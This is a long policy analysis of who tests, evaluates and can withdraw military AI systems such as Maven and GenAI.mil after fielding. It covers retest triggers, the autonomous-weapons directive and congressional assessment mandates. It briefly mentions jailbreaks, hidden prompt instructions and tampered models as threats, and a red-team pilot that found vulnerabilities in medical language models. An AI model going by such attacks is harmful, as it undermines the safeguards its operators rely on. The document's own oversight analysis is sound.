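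The danger is that a loose trigger helps the manager stay on schedule. A busy manager may well choose overall recall in good faith, because it is easy to calculate and to explain to a superior, but in the example it completely hides the drop in desert recall.

The main checks on the manager are consultation with the test agency, test data that the contractor has not seen, and approval of the test strategy. All three depend on people outside the program office having enough time. Under the software manual, test agencies are expected to join in software development only "as resources allow", and the 2025 cuts left the test director's office short of staff.

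Approval is a stronger check for programs on the oversight list, because the test director, who approves their test strategies, is not responsible for delivering the systems. For other programs, the milestone decision authority approves the strategy and oversees cost and schedule as well as performance. That official has good reason to avoid a failure in combat, but also has a reason to avoid retesting, which would delay the program now to prevent a failure that might never happen.

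Under Section 218, the service's test organizations write the test strategy for new software programs, so the program office has less control over it. Even if the vehicle finder were one of these programs, the test director could not make the Army adopt a retest trigger that would have caught its drop in performance in the desert.

The test agency's duty to test when the data are insufficient may be the best protection on paper, because it applies without a trigger. But the agency must learn of the update in time to act. The instruction requires the manager to tell the integrated test team about program changes as close to real time as possible, so this notice is almost as important as the triggers.

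### Stricter rules for autonomous weapons

When a service changes an autonomous weapon, people outside the program office have more say in whether to test it again. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, though a rewrite has been proposed. The directive does not cover the vehicle finder while it runs on an unarmed drone and shows boxes to an analyst. If the Army puts the same model on an armed drone to point out targets for an operator to choose, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon. A drone that can select and attack targets without further input from an operator is an autonomous weapon.

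After the initial operational test, any change to either kind of weapon must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that it has not degraded critical safety features. This applies whatever the weapon's acquisition pathway and whether or not it is on the oversight list. The directive essentially describes regression testing, though it does not use the term. Testers must use the best methods available to the Department, with automated tools where feasible, and must look for new operating states.

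An operating state is a condition the system can be in, such as searching, tracking, attacking or breaking off. If an update lets an armed drone circle and wait when it loses sight of a target, waiting is a new state, and testers have to find out how the drone behaves in it. If the drone can also go straight from waiting to attacking, the update has changed the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states. Such a change may require a follow-on operational test of the whole weapon.

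The directive gives the test director authority to decide which of these tests a change needs. Title 10 doesn't give the director this authority, but the directive binds the services as policy because the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved it. The directive's force is less certain for weapon software covered by section 218, which limits the director's powers over testing.

The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it, in coordination with the director and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, for changes that call for more testing. This is meant to provide sufficient confidence that the weapon will avoid attacking the wrong targets and resist interference. An update that made the weapon miss more tanks at night might therefore receive less scrutiny under the directive than one that made it mistake buses for tanks.

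#### When a change needs senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain defensive systems, such as an operator-supervised weapon that shoots down missiles aimed at a base.

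An update can make both approvals necessary again. The Department of Defense's directive requires them when the weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. If officials approved a drone only for attacking air-defense radars, an update that let it attack supply trucks would probably need a new review. An update that helps it recognize the same radars in snow is harder to classify, because it changes the algorithm and perhaps the intended environment. The directive gives no measure of how large a change must be.

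The service that owns the weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. The service can ask a working group whether a review is necessary. The group includes representatives of the senior reviewers, the Department's lawyers, the test director and the Chief Digital and AI Officer. But the group advises only on request, so the organization that wants the update is again the first to judge whether it needs review. Separately, the service must arrange a legal review of any intended modification.

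When military need is urgent, any of the four senior officials can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review. A waiver does not remove the directive's separate requirement to test the changed weapon. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Department to report waivers to Congress. If the service decides that an update is not substantial enough for a new review, it needs no waiver, so Congress would not learn of that decision from these reports.

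## What do combatant commands and using units decide?

A combatant commander decides whether to use a system that a service supplies, for which missions, and with what human checks. The commander makes these decisions by comparing the system with whatever else the command has available at the time. Testers, not commanders, make the formal finding on whether the system is effective, and they judge it against its mission.

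### What a commander may decide

Section 164 of Title 10 gives each combatant commander authority to direct all aspects of the command's military operations and to employ its forces as the commander thinks necessary for assigned missions. That includes choosing which tools the forces use. For example, the commander in Europe can let the brigade use the hypothetical vehicle finder for reconnaissance but forbid planners to use it to count enemy losses. Section 164 does not make either decision depend on a test report.

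| Decision | Source of the power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the system | Section 164 of Title 10 | The service must supply it, and the authorizing official must permit it on the network |
| For which missions | Section 164 | For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 |
| With what human checks | Joint targeting doctrine and rules of engagement | The law of war and the Secretary's orders |

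Under Joint Publication 3-60, the military's targeting doctrine, the joint force commander sets targeting guidance and decides who may approve an attack. The doctrine describes two checks on a proposed target. In vetting, intelligence staff examine whether the information about the target is accurate. In validation, the staff confirm that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A commander can add other checks, such as requiring a second sensor to confirm each vehicle that a model marks.

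Commanders have less freedom with weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires them to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way consistent with how the weapons were designed and tested. A commander who sent an armed drone into a snowy town would struggle to meet that standard if the drone had been tested only in the desert. The vehicle finder's drone is unarmed, so the same commander could move it from desert to snow without breaking this rule.

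A commander can sensibly use a model that would fail a test. In the European winter, the vehicle finder's recall is 54 percent. If the Army requires 80 percent, the test agency will report that the model falls short. But suppose the brigade's analysts have time to watch only 30 percent of the drone video, and spot 90 percent of the vehicles in it. Without the model they find 27 percent of all the vehicles, half as many as the model marks. The brigade would do better without the model only if its analysts could watch more than 60 percent of the video. The commander's decision therefore depends on how many analysts the brigade has, which doesn't affect the test agency's finding. Because units may use a system simply for lack of analysts, wide use is weak evidence that it is effective.

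### How the Air Force hands testing to its users

Air Force users can formally take over operational testing after the initial test. The Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center normally tests a major program first. A major command, such as Air Combat Command, which equips and trains the fighter force, can then run a force development evaluation. The Air Force's long-standing test instruction, 99-103, classifies this as a type of operational test. A major command can use it to examine a routine software change, confirm that the program office has fixed an earlier fault, or see how a fielded system performs against a new threat.

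In the earlier example, the contractor retrains a fighter's radar-recognition model six months after fielding. Air Combat Command can have its 53rd Wing, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, test the new version. The wing plans the evaluation and runs it with its own aircrews, engineers and analysts. They might fly the old and new versions against the same simulated radars, including types missing from the training data. As with other operational tests, the test director may have to approve the plan.

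The head of the command's test organization, or a more senior officer in the command, normally signs the report. The command's headquarters then considers the report when deciding whether its squadrons should take the new version, but is not bound by it. The program office has to respond to the faults that testers record in deficiency reports, but it can postpone a repair when money is short or the risk seems small.

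Despite its name, Air Combat Command is part of the Air Force and not a combatant command. When its fighters deploy to the Middle East, US Central Command directs their missions, but Air Combat Command keeps evaluation authority over them. Most combatant commands have no comparable test organization for the equipment the services send them. Special Operations Command is a partial exception, because the law lets it develop and buy some of its own equipment.

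A force development evaluation provides users with trained testers, a written plan and a range where the testers know the position of every radar. It is less independent than a test by the Air Force's test agency, because the testers work for the command that wants the upgrade. It suits an occasional upgrade better than a model that changes every month. AI was unfamiliar to Air Force testers in 2023, when one speaker told the National Academies committee, "We are not classically trained to do this".

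### Who owns Maven and who uses it

Maven's users span every service and combatant command, so no single major command can evaluate it for all of them. The name can mean Project Maven, which began as an effort to find objects in drone video and satellite images, or the Maven Smart System. The latter is the platform where users see those detections beside other intelligence, compare the available weapons and assign targets.

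Ownership of Maven has moved several times. The history up to 2023 comes from the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) by the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA OIG), which analyzes imagery for the Department. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the March 2026 memo that ordered the latest transfer.

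| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon's intelligence under secretariat establishes Project Maven |
| December 2022 | The imagery agency takes over the imagery work, and the Chief Digital and AI Officer's office takes the rest |
| 7 November 2023 | The imagery agency's part becomes a program of record, with its own place in the defense budget |
| 9 March 2026 | The Deputy Secretary orders the agency to hand its duties for the Smart System to the AI office, and directs officials to make the platform a program of record by the end of September |

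The imagery agency and the AI office came to supply different parts of what a user sees. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that the agency produced computer-vision models while the AI office paid for the platform's licenses and managed its text-based functions. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user who finds an error on the map may have to work out whether it came from a detection model, an old database or the software that joined them before knowing which office to tell.

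In the March memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" for the platform. He told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who was already responsible for the AI office and developmental testing, to take over as the platform's authorizing official. The Under Secretary was also to adjust the timeline if any part of the transfer would harm delivery to users. After the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, its description of itself, published by Soldier Systems (2026), still listed Maven among the programs it supports.

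The first large contract for the Maven Smart System, in May 2024, covered Central, European, Indo-Pacific, Northern and Transportation Commands. By March 2026 every combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The number of users doubled during the war with Iran, from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a deputy under secretary quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

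Few commands have discussed their experience in public. When DefenseScoop asked all 11 whether the transfer might disrupt their use of Maven, Northern Command said it expected no disruption and Transportation Command said it had no concerns. The others declined to comment, gave general statements or referred the questions to the Pentagon.

### What the public results measure

The public figures on Maven mostly concern speed and staffing. Only one set concerns accuracy, and it dates from 2024 or earlier.

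| Result | Date and setting | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 60 percent accuracy in identifying objects, against 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in adverse conditions | Published in 2024 | Department of Defense data |
| About 20 people matched the performance of a wartime cell of more than 2,000 | Scarlet Dragon exercises, 2023–24 | An assessment that CSIS quotes |
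| More than 1,000 targets struck with Maven's help in 24 hours | Start of the Iran war, 2026 | CSIS |
| 13,000 targets struck with Maven's help in 38 days | Iran war, 2026 | Chief Digital and AI Officer |

The accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published, and Air Force Times repeats them without defining accuracy. If 60 percent is precision, analysts can catch many of the errors by checking the labels. If it is recall, they cannot, because the objects the model missed have no labels. The score in bad conditions was less than half the overall score, which suggests that weather matters a great deal. The figures cannot show how well the current models perform, because the agency has had more than two years to change them.

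The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, and the assessment compared its targeting cell with the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about one percent as many people. However, the comparison sets an exercise against a war two decades earlier, with different sensors, networks and enemies, so it cannot isolate Maven's contribution. It also measures staff size rather than accuracy, and a smaller staff may handle targets just as quickly while making more or fewer mistakes.

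The Iran figures come from real operations but measure only output. The thousand targets reported for the first day average one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at the same time. Over the whole 38 days, the average was about 340 a day. Accounts differ on what the first day's thousand counts. CSIS counts targets that US forces struck, while *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes roughly 1,000 that Central Command generated and prioritized through Maven with Anthropic's Claude, a commercial language model. Neither total shows how many targets were correctly identified.

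None of these figures comes from the test director, who appears not to have published an evaluation of the Maven Smart System. The director's most recent annual report, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers tests in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, so it cannot include an evaluation of the system's performance in the Iran war. The director also writes classified reports, so the system may have been tested without a public evaluation.

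### Can users judge the system they use?

Users see the real enemy, weather and data, which no test agency can reproduce, and they suffer if the system fails. The unit in the field will usually be the first to meet conditions absent from the training data. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns that technical scores may not correlate directly with performance in operations. It recommends that program offices keep revising their measures with both testers and operators.

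Users also change how a system works in practice. Cameron Stanley, the Chief Digital and AI Officer, told Harper's conference that people in the operational community take the process built around Maven's algorithms and "reconstruct it" to improve things. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, attributes much of Maven's success to its having "very little structure" (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026). A test agency working from last year's plan could easily evaluate a way of using Maven that units have since abandoned.

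But people can like a tool without knowing how often it is wrong. To find out, they need ground truth, a reliable record of what was there. The brigade could get some of that record by picking 200 of the vehicle finder's boxes at random and checking each against a sharper image. If precision were still 90 percent, about 20 boxes would be wrong, and if it had fallen to 80 percent, about 40 would be. At three minutes a box, the work would take only ten hours.

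Recall takes far more work to measure, because analysts have to search the video that the model left unmarked. If a vehicle appears on average every ten minutes, finding 200 of them means watching more than 33 hours of video, and tired analysts will miss some too. A brigade that needs the model because it is short of analysts will find it hard to spare one for a week. Software could reduce the work by recording the model's inputs and outputs. The National Academies committee wanted sensors and platforms to capture such data from the start, but that is the program office's job, and a unit cannot easily add it during a war.

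#### The Minab school strike

The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how hard it can be to obtain ground truth even without a faulty model. A Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School on 28 February 2026. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter cites reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, about 120 of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data.

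Later accounts describe failures in human checks. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the relevant computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

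These accounts do not establish that Maven or any AI model caused the strike, but they do bear on who can evaluate such a system. A test that scored a model on finding buildings would have counted finding this one as a success, because the building was there. The error was in the record of the building's use. Testers could catch that kind of error only by examining the whole process, including its databases and the time staff have for vetting. Users run that process every day, but their own haste or neglect may be part of the problem.

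A command also has an awkward role in investigations of its own operations. Investigators of the Iran school strike gave their findings in April to Central Command, whose forces had been fighting the war. An official told KEYT that the later delay was due to a need to examine failures that went back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were still demanding the findings on 13 July. Senators addressed their letter to the Secretary of Defense and the head of Central Command.

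#### Staff, time and dependence

Commands have also lost people who could help them learn from mistakes. The Department's inspector general examined cuts to the staff and funding for preventing and responding to civilian harm. That work includes finding out whom a strike killed, which is one of the few sources of ground truth in a war. Officials at the Joint Staff and the regional combatant commands told the inspector general that eliminating the work "decreases readiness" and increases the risk to missions, according to The Intercept (2026).

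Dependence on the software may be harder to fix than a shortage of staff. If a targeting cell of 20 people does work that once took 2,000, a command that switches the software off would have to accept far fewer targets or find many more people. This gives even honest officers a strong reason to interpret doubtful evidence in the tool's favor. In principle, a commander can always order a unit to stop using a system, but the order would disrupt operations more as the staff shrinks.

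Users can still supply good evidence if someone else chooses the sample and keeps the results. For example, the brigade's analysts could check the model's bounding boxes, while the test agency selected the video, held the results and compared them across units. The commander would be free to use a poor model if no better one were available, but would know how poorly it performed.

Such evidence helps only if it reaches an office that can improve the model. In February 2026, the inspectors general of the Department and the imagery agency reported jointly on how the agency had built Maven into its work and supplied it to the rest of the Department. They found significant progress, including operational use by the combatant commands, but no formal process for prioritizing and standardizing Maven's AI capabilities or the work of sustaining them. According to NGA OIG, they recommended a documented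 process, including a way to submit, rank and address requests for capabilities. A command that needed a model to work better in snow would depend on such a process.

The public summary includes no accuracy figures and no information on whether users notice the models' mistakes. The full report is classified, and DoD OIG offers no redacted version. A second report, Department of Defense OIG's *Management Advisory*, is also classified, but in its full title the inspector general urges the Department to standardize its targeting terms. If commands use the same words differently, their results will be hard to combine. Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) began in June 2026 and covers AI recommendations that are still open, including the one on Maven.

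## Who evaluates commercial and generative models?

The Department of Defense's manual on operational tests of AI excludes generative AI, the kind of model that the department's staff now use most widely, which produces text, images or code on request. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The test director's office, which wrote the manual, intended to update it when test procedures for these models "mature", but set no date.

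A generative system may still need an operational test, because the Department's general testing instruction does not exclude it. For example, a test agency might have to test a chatbot that helps a brigade plan an attack, but without the AI manual's rules on independent test datasets, version tracking and drift. The manual also doesn't cover a model that learned to fly a drone by trial and error in a simulator. Directive 3000.09 would still require tests after a change if the drone were an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

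The manual's methods don't transfer easily to a chatbot. Testers can score the hypothetical vehicle finder against an answer key because each image either contains a vehicle or does not. If a chatbot summarizes patrol reports, two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common, and the same request can produce a different answer the next day. Testers can still get a useful measure by having experts list the ten most important facts in each of 200 reports, then counting the facts that the summaries omit and the false statements they add. But someone has to read every summary, and the result covers only one of the many things people ask a chatbot to do.

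### Guidance from the AI office

Most of the Department's work on testing generative models has come from the Chief Digital and AI Officer's office, which also supplies the models. In August 2023 the Deputy Secretary set up Task Force Lima inside the office to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI, according to the office's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). The office then hired Scale AI to build tests for military tasks such as organizing the findings of after-action reports (DefenseScoop, 2024). It also asked outside experts what was missing from methods for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. ExecutiveGov's report on that request identified the assessment and assurance division as the office's tester of AI.

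Two days after the AI manual took effect, CDAO published a toolkit for generative AI, which it announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit gives project leaders assessments to carry out, so they evaluate their own projects.

The office also led a red-team pilot, in which people tried to make language models for military medicine fail. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the pilot found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic biases that could affect the military's healthcare system. A security review would probably have missed those biases. But red-teaming collects examples of failure and does not measure how often a clinic's ordinary users would encounter them.

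Neither the toolkit nor the pilot replaces an operational test by people from outside the supplying office.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Department until mid-June 2026 to adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The standards cover threats such as tampered models, hidden instructions in a prompt and "jailbreaks" that get around a model's safeguards. A chatbot that resists all of these could still misstate a regulation. Another section of the act requires test standards for performance and safety in common uses of AI, but it applies to the intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

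### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo that prioritizes speed (Department of War, 2026). In it, he told the Chief Digital and AI Officer to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users "within 30 days of public release", and made this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. He also wanted the Department to support rapid model updates at every level of command.

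The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the Department must eliminate when they slow experiments and fielding. He also listed the authorization to operate, which is the authorizing official's permission for a system to run on a network.

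Hegseth directed the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. It can waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other problems for immediate resolution. In a speech reported by Air University, he described what appears to be the same body as a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can take matters to the Deputy Secretary.

The board can't waive statutory requirements, such as section 4171's initial operational test. But Congress has left most of the rules on testing after fielding to the Department. The retest triggers, follow-on tests and independent test dataset all come from an instruction or a manual, and the memo makes no exception for testing, so the board could in principle waive any of them. The memo also doesn't require the board to tell Congress or the test director about a waiver, whereas Congress must be told about waivers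 of the senior review for autonomous weapons.

One under secretary oversees the board, the AI office and developmental testing. That under secretary's organization can therefore supply a model, guide its early testing and waive policy requirements that hinder it.

Hegseth's memo requires the AI office to track how much people use each system after deployment and how it affects missions. The Department will base future funding mainly on those results. Mission impact could be a demanding measure if the office checks the quality of the work. Usage is a poor measure, partly because Hegseth told all staff to use the Department's chatbot platform. Lopez quotes his message in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*: "I expect every member of the department to log in."

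### How a model reaches GenAI.mil

That platform is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. By then more than 1.7 million people had used the platform, according to MeriTalk. A contract dispute with the Pentagon prevented the planned addition of Anthropic's Claude.

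Before a model reaches these users, the vendor develops it, tests it and adapts it for government. The model then needs a computing environment approved for the Department's data, and an authorizing official must accept the cybersecurity risk. The AI office makes the product available through the platform.

All three products have clearance at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). An impact level describes how well the environment protects data, not how often the chatbot gives wrong answers. When it announced the platform, the Department of War called the tools "secure for operational use" on the basis of this certification. It also claimed that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces" hallucinations, or invented answers, but the clearance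 does not test that claim.

The strategy adds one check on a model's answers by requiring benchmarks for "model objectivity", which the AI office had until 9 April 2026 to set. The benchmarks are meant to exclude models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful responses. A model could pass them and still be bad at other tasks, such as summarizing a supply report.

Stanley, the head of the AI office, said in mid-2026 that security authorization alone could take up to two years, so a model might be out of date before anyone used it (reported by Edwards). The Department was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to do some of the compliance paperwork. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 act also requires deadlines for authorizing officials who review cloud-hosted software. These changes could shorten the wait considerably, but they would not add a test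 of accuracy.

No one outside the AI office appears to have a clear duty to test the models on GenAI.mil. The test director's powers mainly concern weapons and combat equipment, and no single service's test agency is responsible for a platform that serves the whole Department. DefenseScoop reported that users and experts raised concerns after the first rollout about an apparent lack of rigorous evaluation. Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service about the August launch, mentioned security clearances and training but no test of the models' answers.

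He did suggest that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". Comparing three chatbots will expose some mistakes. But their makers train them on much of the same public text, so all three may repeat the same error. When they disagree, the user still needs a reliable source to tell which is right.

Errors in these models matter more when the military uses them for more than office work. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project that uses AI agents to speed up battle management and targeting. According to Federal News Network, the Pentagon also plans to put more models on GenAI.mil at every classification level.

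### The assessment team Congress ordered

Congress has ordered the Department to assess its AI models more broadly. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Secretary to set up a cross-functional team, a group drawn from several offices, to write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Department uses. The Chief Digital and AI Officer leads the team. Its other members must represent:

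- the Department's Chief Information Officer
- the chief AI officers and chief information officers of the military departments, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff
- the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering
- the senior acquisition official of each military department

The list includes the people who buy and run AI systems but leaves out the test director and the services' test agencies. The Secretary may add "such other components" as he thinks appropriate, so he could include the testers but isn't required to.

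The team's framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. It must also set methods for assessing models and "time periods for validating" them. The team has to match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a chatbot that drafts travel orders should need less scrutiny than one that ranks targets. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models before the Department adopts them and set up a process for approving particular uses. The Department may also rely on other federal agencies' assessments, which could save work but may not cover military tasks.

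The same section directs the Secretary to choose "functional leads", organizations that know a field such as medicine or logistics and can set standards for AI used in it. Congress itself gave the Chief Digital and AI Officer this role for business systems, and the job of issuing guidance on commercial AI models. As a result, the officer would lead the team that writes the framework for evaluating the Department's main chatbots, which the officer also supplies.

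#### Which systems count as major

The Secretary must use the framework to assess every "major artificial intelligence system". A system is major only if it meets all three conditions:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government classes as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the Department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or other work of the Department.

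A system used only for research, development or testing does not count until the Department deploys it. The vehicle finder and the test model in this table are invented.

| System | Users | Would the Secretary have to assess it? |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | More than 1.7 million | Probably |
| Maven Smart System | More than 100,000 | Probably |
| Vehicle finder in one brigade | 60 | No, because it has too few users |
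| Language model that engineers are still testing | 2,000 | No, because the Department has not deployed it |

GenAI.mil has 3,400 times the number of users that triggers the mandatory assessment. But the number of users is a poor measure of the harm a mistake can do. The targeting cell in the Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises had about 20 people, so a model built only for a cell like that would not have to be assessed. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) makes the same criticism, arguing that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have very few users.

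The first condition also relates to security, because it concerns the consequences of someone compromising the connected information system. But a targeting model can do serious harm through an error even on a secure network.

Congress also does not specify whether GenAI.mil is one system or several. If the platform counts as one, the Secretary could try to meet the requirement with a single assessment covering Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. If each product counts separately, it is still unclear under the section whether a new version needs its own assessment.

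#### Has the team started?

Congress set four deadlines.

| Deadline | What the Department must finish |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose the functional leads |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework and governance structure |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

The Department appears not to have publicly announced the team, and no framework or guideline from the team had come to light by early December 2026. The Department may still have met the first deadline, because it must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step but need not tell the public. If it set up the team on 1 June, the committees should have heard by 1 July. The framework itself isn't due until 2027.

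Even if the Department meets every deadline, the schedule is slower than the strategy's. Seventeen successive 30-day periods fit between the passage of the act and the due date for the framework. A vendor could release a model, the Department could deploy it, and the vendor could replace it several times before the team had to finish its standards. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined, which makes progress hard to judge.

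In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the President gave the Department 120 days to update its buying procedures for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models". That deadline fell on 3 October, nearly eight months before the framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone would coordinate the two efforts.

### The House proposal

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed to put the 30-day goal into law. Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Chief Digital and AI Officer create a framework for deploying AI on department-wide platforms, with the objective of making deployment possible within 30 days after a system becomes publicly available. The framework would have to fit with the AI cybersecurity policy required by a different section 1512, in the fiscal 2026 act.

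The proposed framework includes security tests and supply chain reviews. It would also speed up authorization by letting officials reuse earlier paperwork and rely on security controls already in place. A registry would record each system's version history, performance and security status. These records could help with later evaluation, because an investigator who finds a bad answer needs to know which version produced it.

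One clause requires the framework to comply with "all applicable requirements for test and evaluation" in law, policy and guidance. The House drafters were thus more cautious than Hegseth, whose memo treats testing as a possible blocker. But the clause only preserves existing rules, and the AI manual does not apply to generative models. The clause might also offer little protection against a waiver, since the Department could argue that a rule the board has waived is no longer applicable.

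The officer would have to measure the time needed to evaluate, authorize, deploy and update systems, and report to Congress each year on progress toward the 30-day goal. The proposal requires no similar report on the models' accuracy. A program manager under pressure to improve the published figure would have a reason to choose a shorter test.

Section 1512 had not become law by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only passed in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Congress had not yet agreed on a final text, so the 30-day goal was still only Department policy.

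### Who rechecks a model when the vendor changes it?

Most of these checks help an official decide whether to admit a model to a platform, and few clearly require anyone to evaluate it again afterward.

| Check | What it covers | What happens when the vendor changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization to operate | Cybersecurity | The authorizing official may review the change |
| Objectivity benchmarks | Ideological tuning and truthful answers | The strategy does not require a repeat |
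| Section 1533 assessment | Performance, security and ethics | Depends on the validation periods the team sets |
| House section 1512 (proposed) | Security, version history and performance | The registry would record the new version |

Of the measures already in law, section 1533 offers the best chance of regular evaluation, although it requires only one round of assessments, by January 2028. The framework would apply throughout a model's life if the team set a short validation period or required a check of every new version. With a two-year period, most versions would be released and replaced without being assessed.

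The question was already pressing when ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra. OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a person familiar with the work told DefenseScoop it would arrive soon. The vendor knows what it changed and can test the new model on general tasks, but it may know much less about how a logistics office in Germany uses the old one.

Suppose testers run two versions on the 200 patrol reports described earlier, which contain 2,000 important facts. The old version leaves out 120 facts and adds 20 false statements. The new one leaves out 60 facts but adds 60 false statements. The vendor could fairly advertise more complete summaries. An analyst who checks each summary against the original might prefer the new version, but a planner who reads only the summary could be worse off. The AI office would discover the change only if somebody ran the same test on both versions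 and counted omissions and false statements separately.

Users had also built more than 100,000 custom AI agents on top of these models in GenAI.mil by July 2026, according to Edwards. Each agent depends on a model that its creator does not control, so a model update can change how the agent behaves even if nobody has edited its instructions. Checking 100,000 agents for ten minutes each would take one person about eight years of full-time work. The office would have to automate most of the checks and reserve human review for the agents whose mistakes matter most.

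The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes a similar arrangement, in which the Department would run its own benchmarks throughout a model's life and keep them in a shared repository, with the Chief Digital and AI Officer coordinating the work. This would reduce the Department's reliance on vendors' tests, but it would not by itself make the evaluator independent, because the coordinating office also supplies the models. Testers would also need to withhold some questions from vendors, as they do with the vehicle finder's images.

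Two other proposals in the House subcommittee's bill deal more directly with models in use. Section 1501 would create a program for reporting AI incidents, including cases in which a system's performance falls materially in real operations. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report problems without retaliation, and the Department could respond by ordering a retest. But users can easily miss some problems, such as one invented fact in a fluent summary.

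Section 1513 would require new policy for AI that influences decisions to use force, including systems that plan operations or recommend targets. The policy would have to include procedures for fielding a system quickly after a material change to its model, and a timetable for reviewing systems already approved. It would cover a language model that helps choose targets but not one that summarizes personnel files. In practice, the personnel office would still rely on employees to check summaries against the original files.

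## Who can restrict or withdraw a fielded model?

Seven parties can limit or remove a fielded AI model, most of them without evidence about how well it works. The test director can only report and recommend.

| Who acts, and how | Usual trigger | Effect | Legal or policy basis | Must it rest on performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program office restores an earlier version | A new version works badly | Units go back to the old model | The manager's control of the system; DoD Manual 5000.101 | No, but it usually does |
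| Authorizing official revokes network permission | The cybersecurity risk is too high | The system leaves the network | DoD Instruction 8510.01 | No, it rests on security |
| Commander forbids or limits use | Doubts about the system, or a new mission | Forces under that command stop or change their use | Section 164 of Title 10 | No, but it can |
| Airworthiness authority suspends flight clearance | Signs of a hazard to flight | The aircraft stay on the ground | DoD Directive 5030.61 and service rules | Yes, but only on flight safety |
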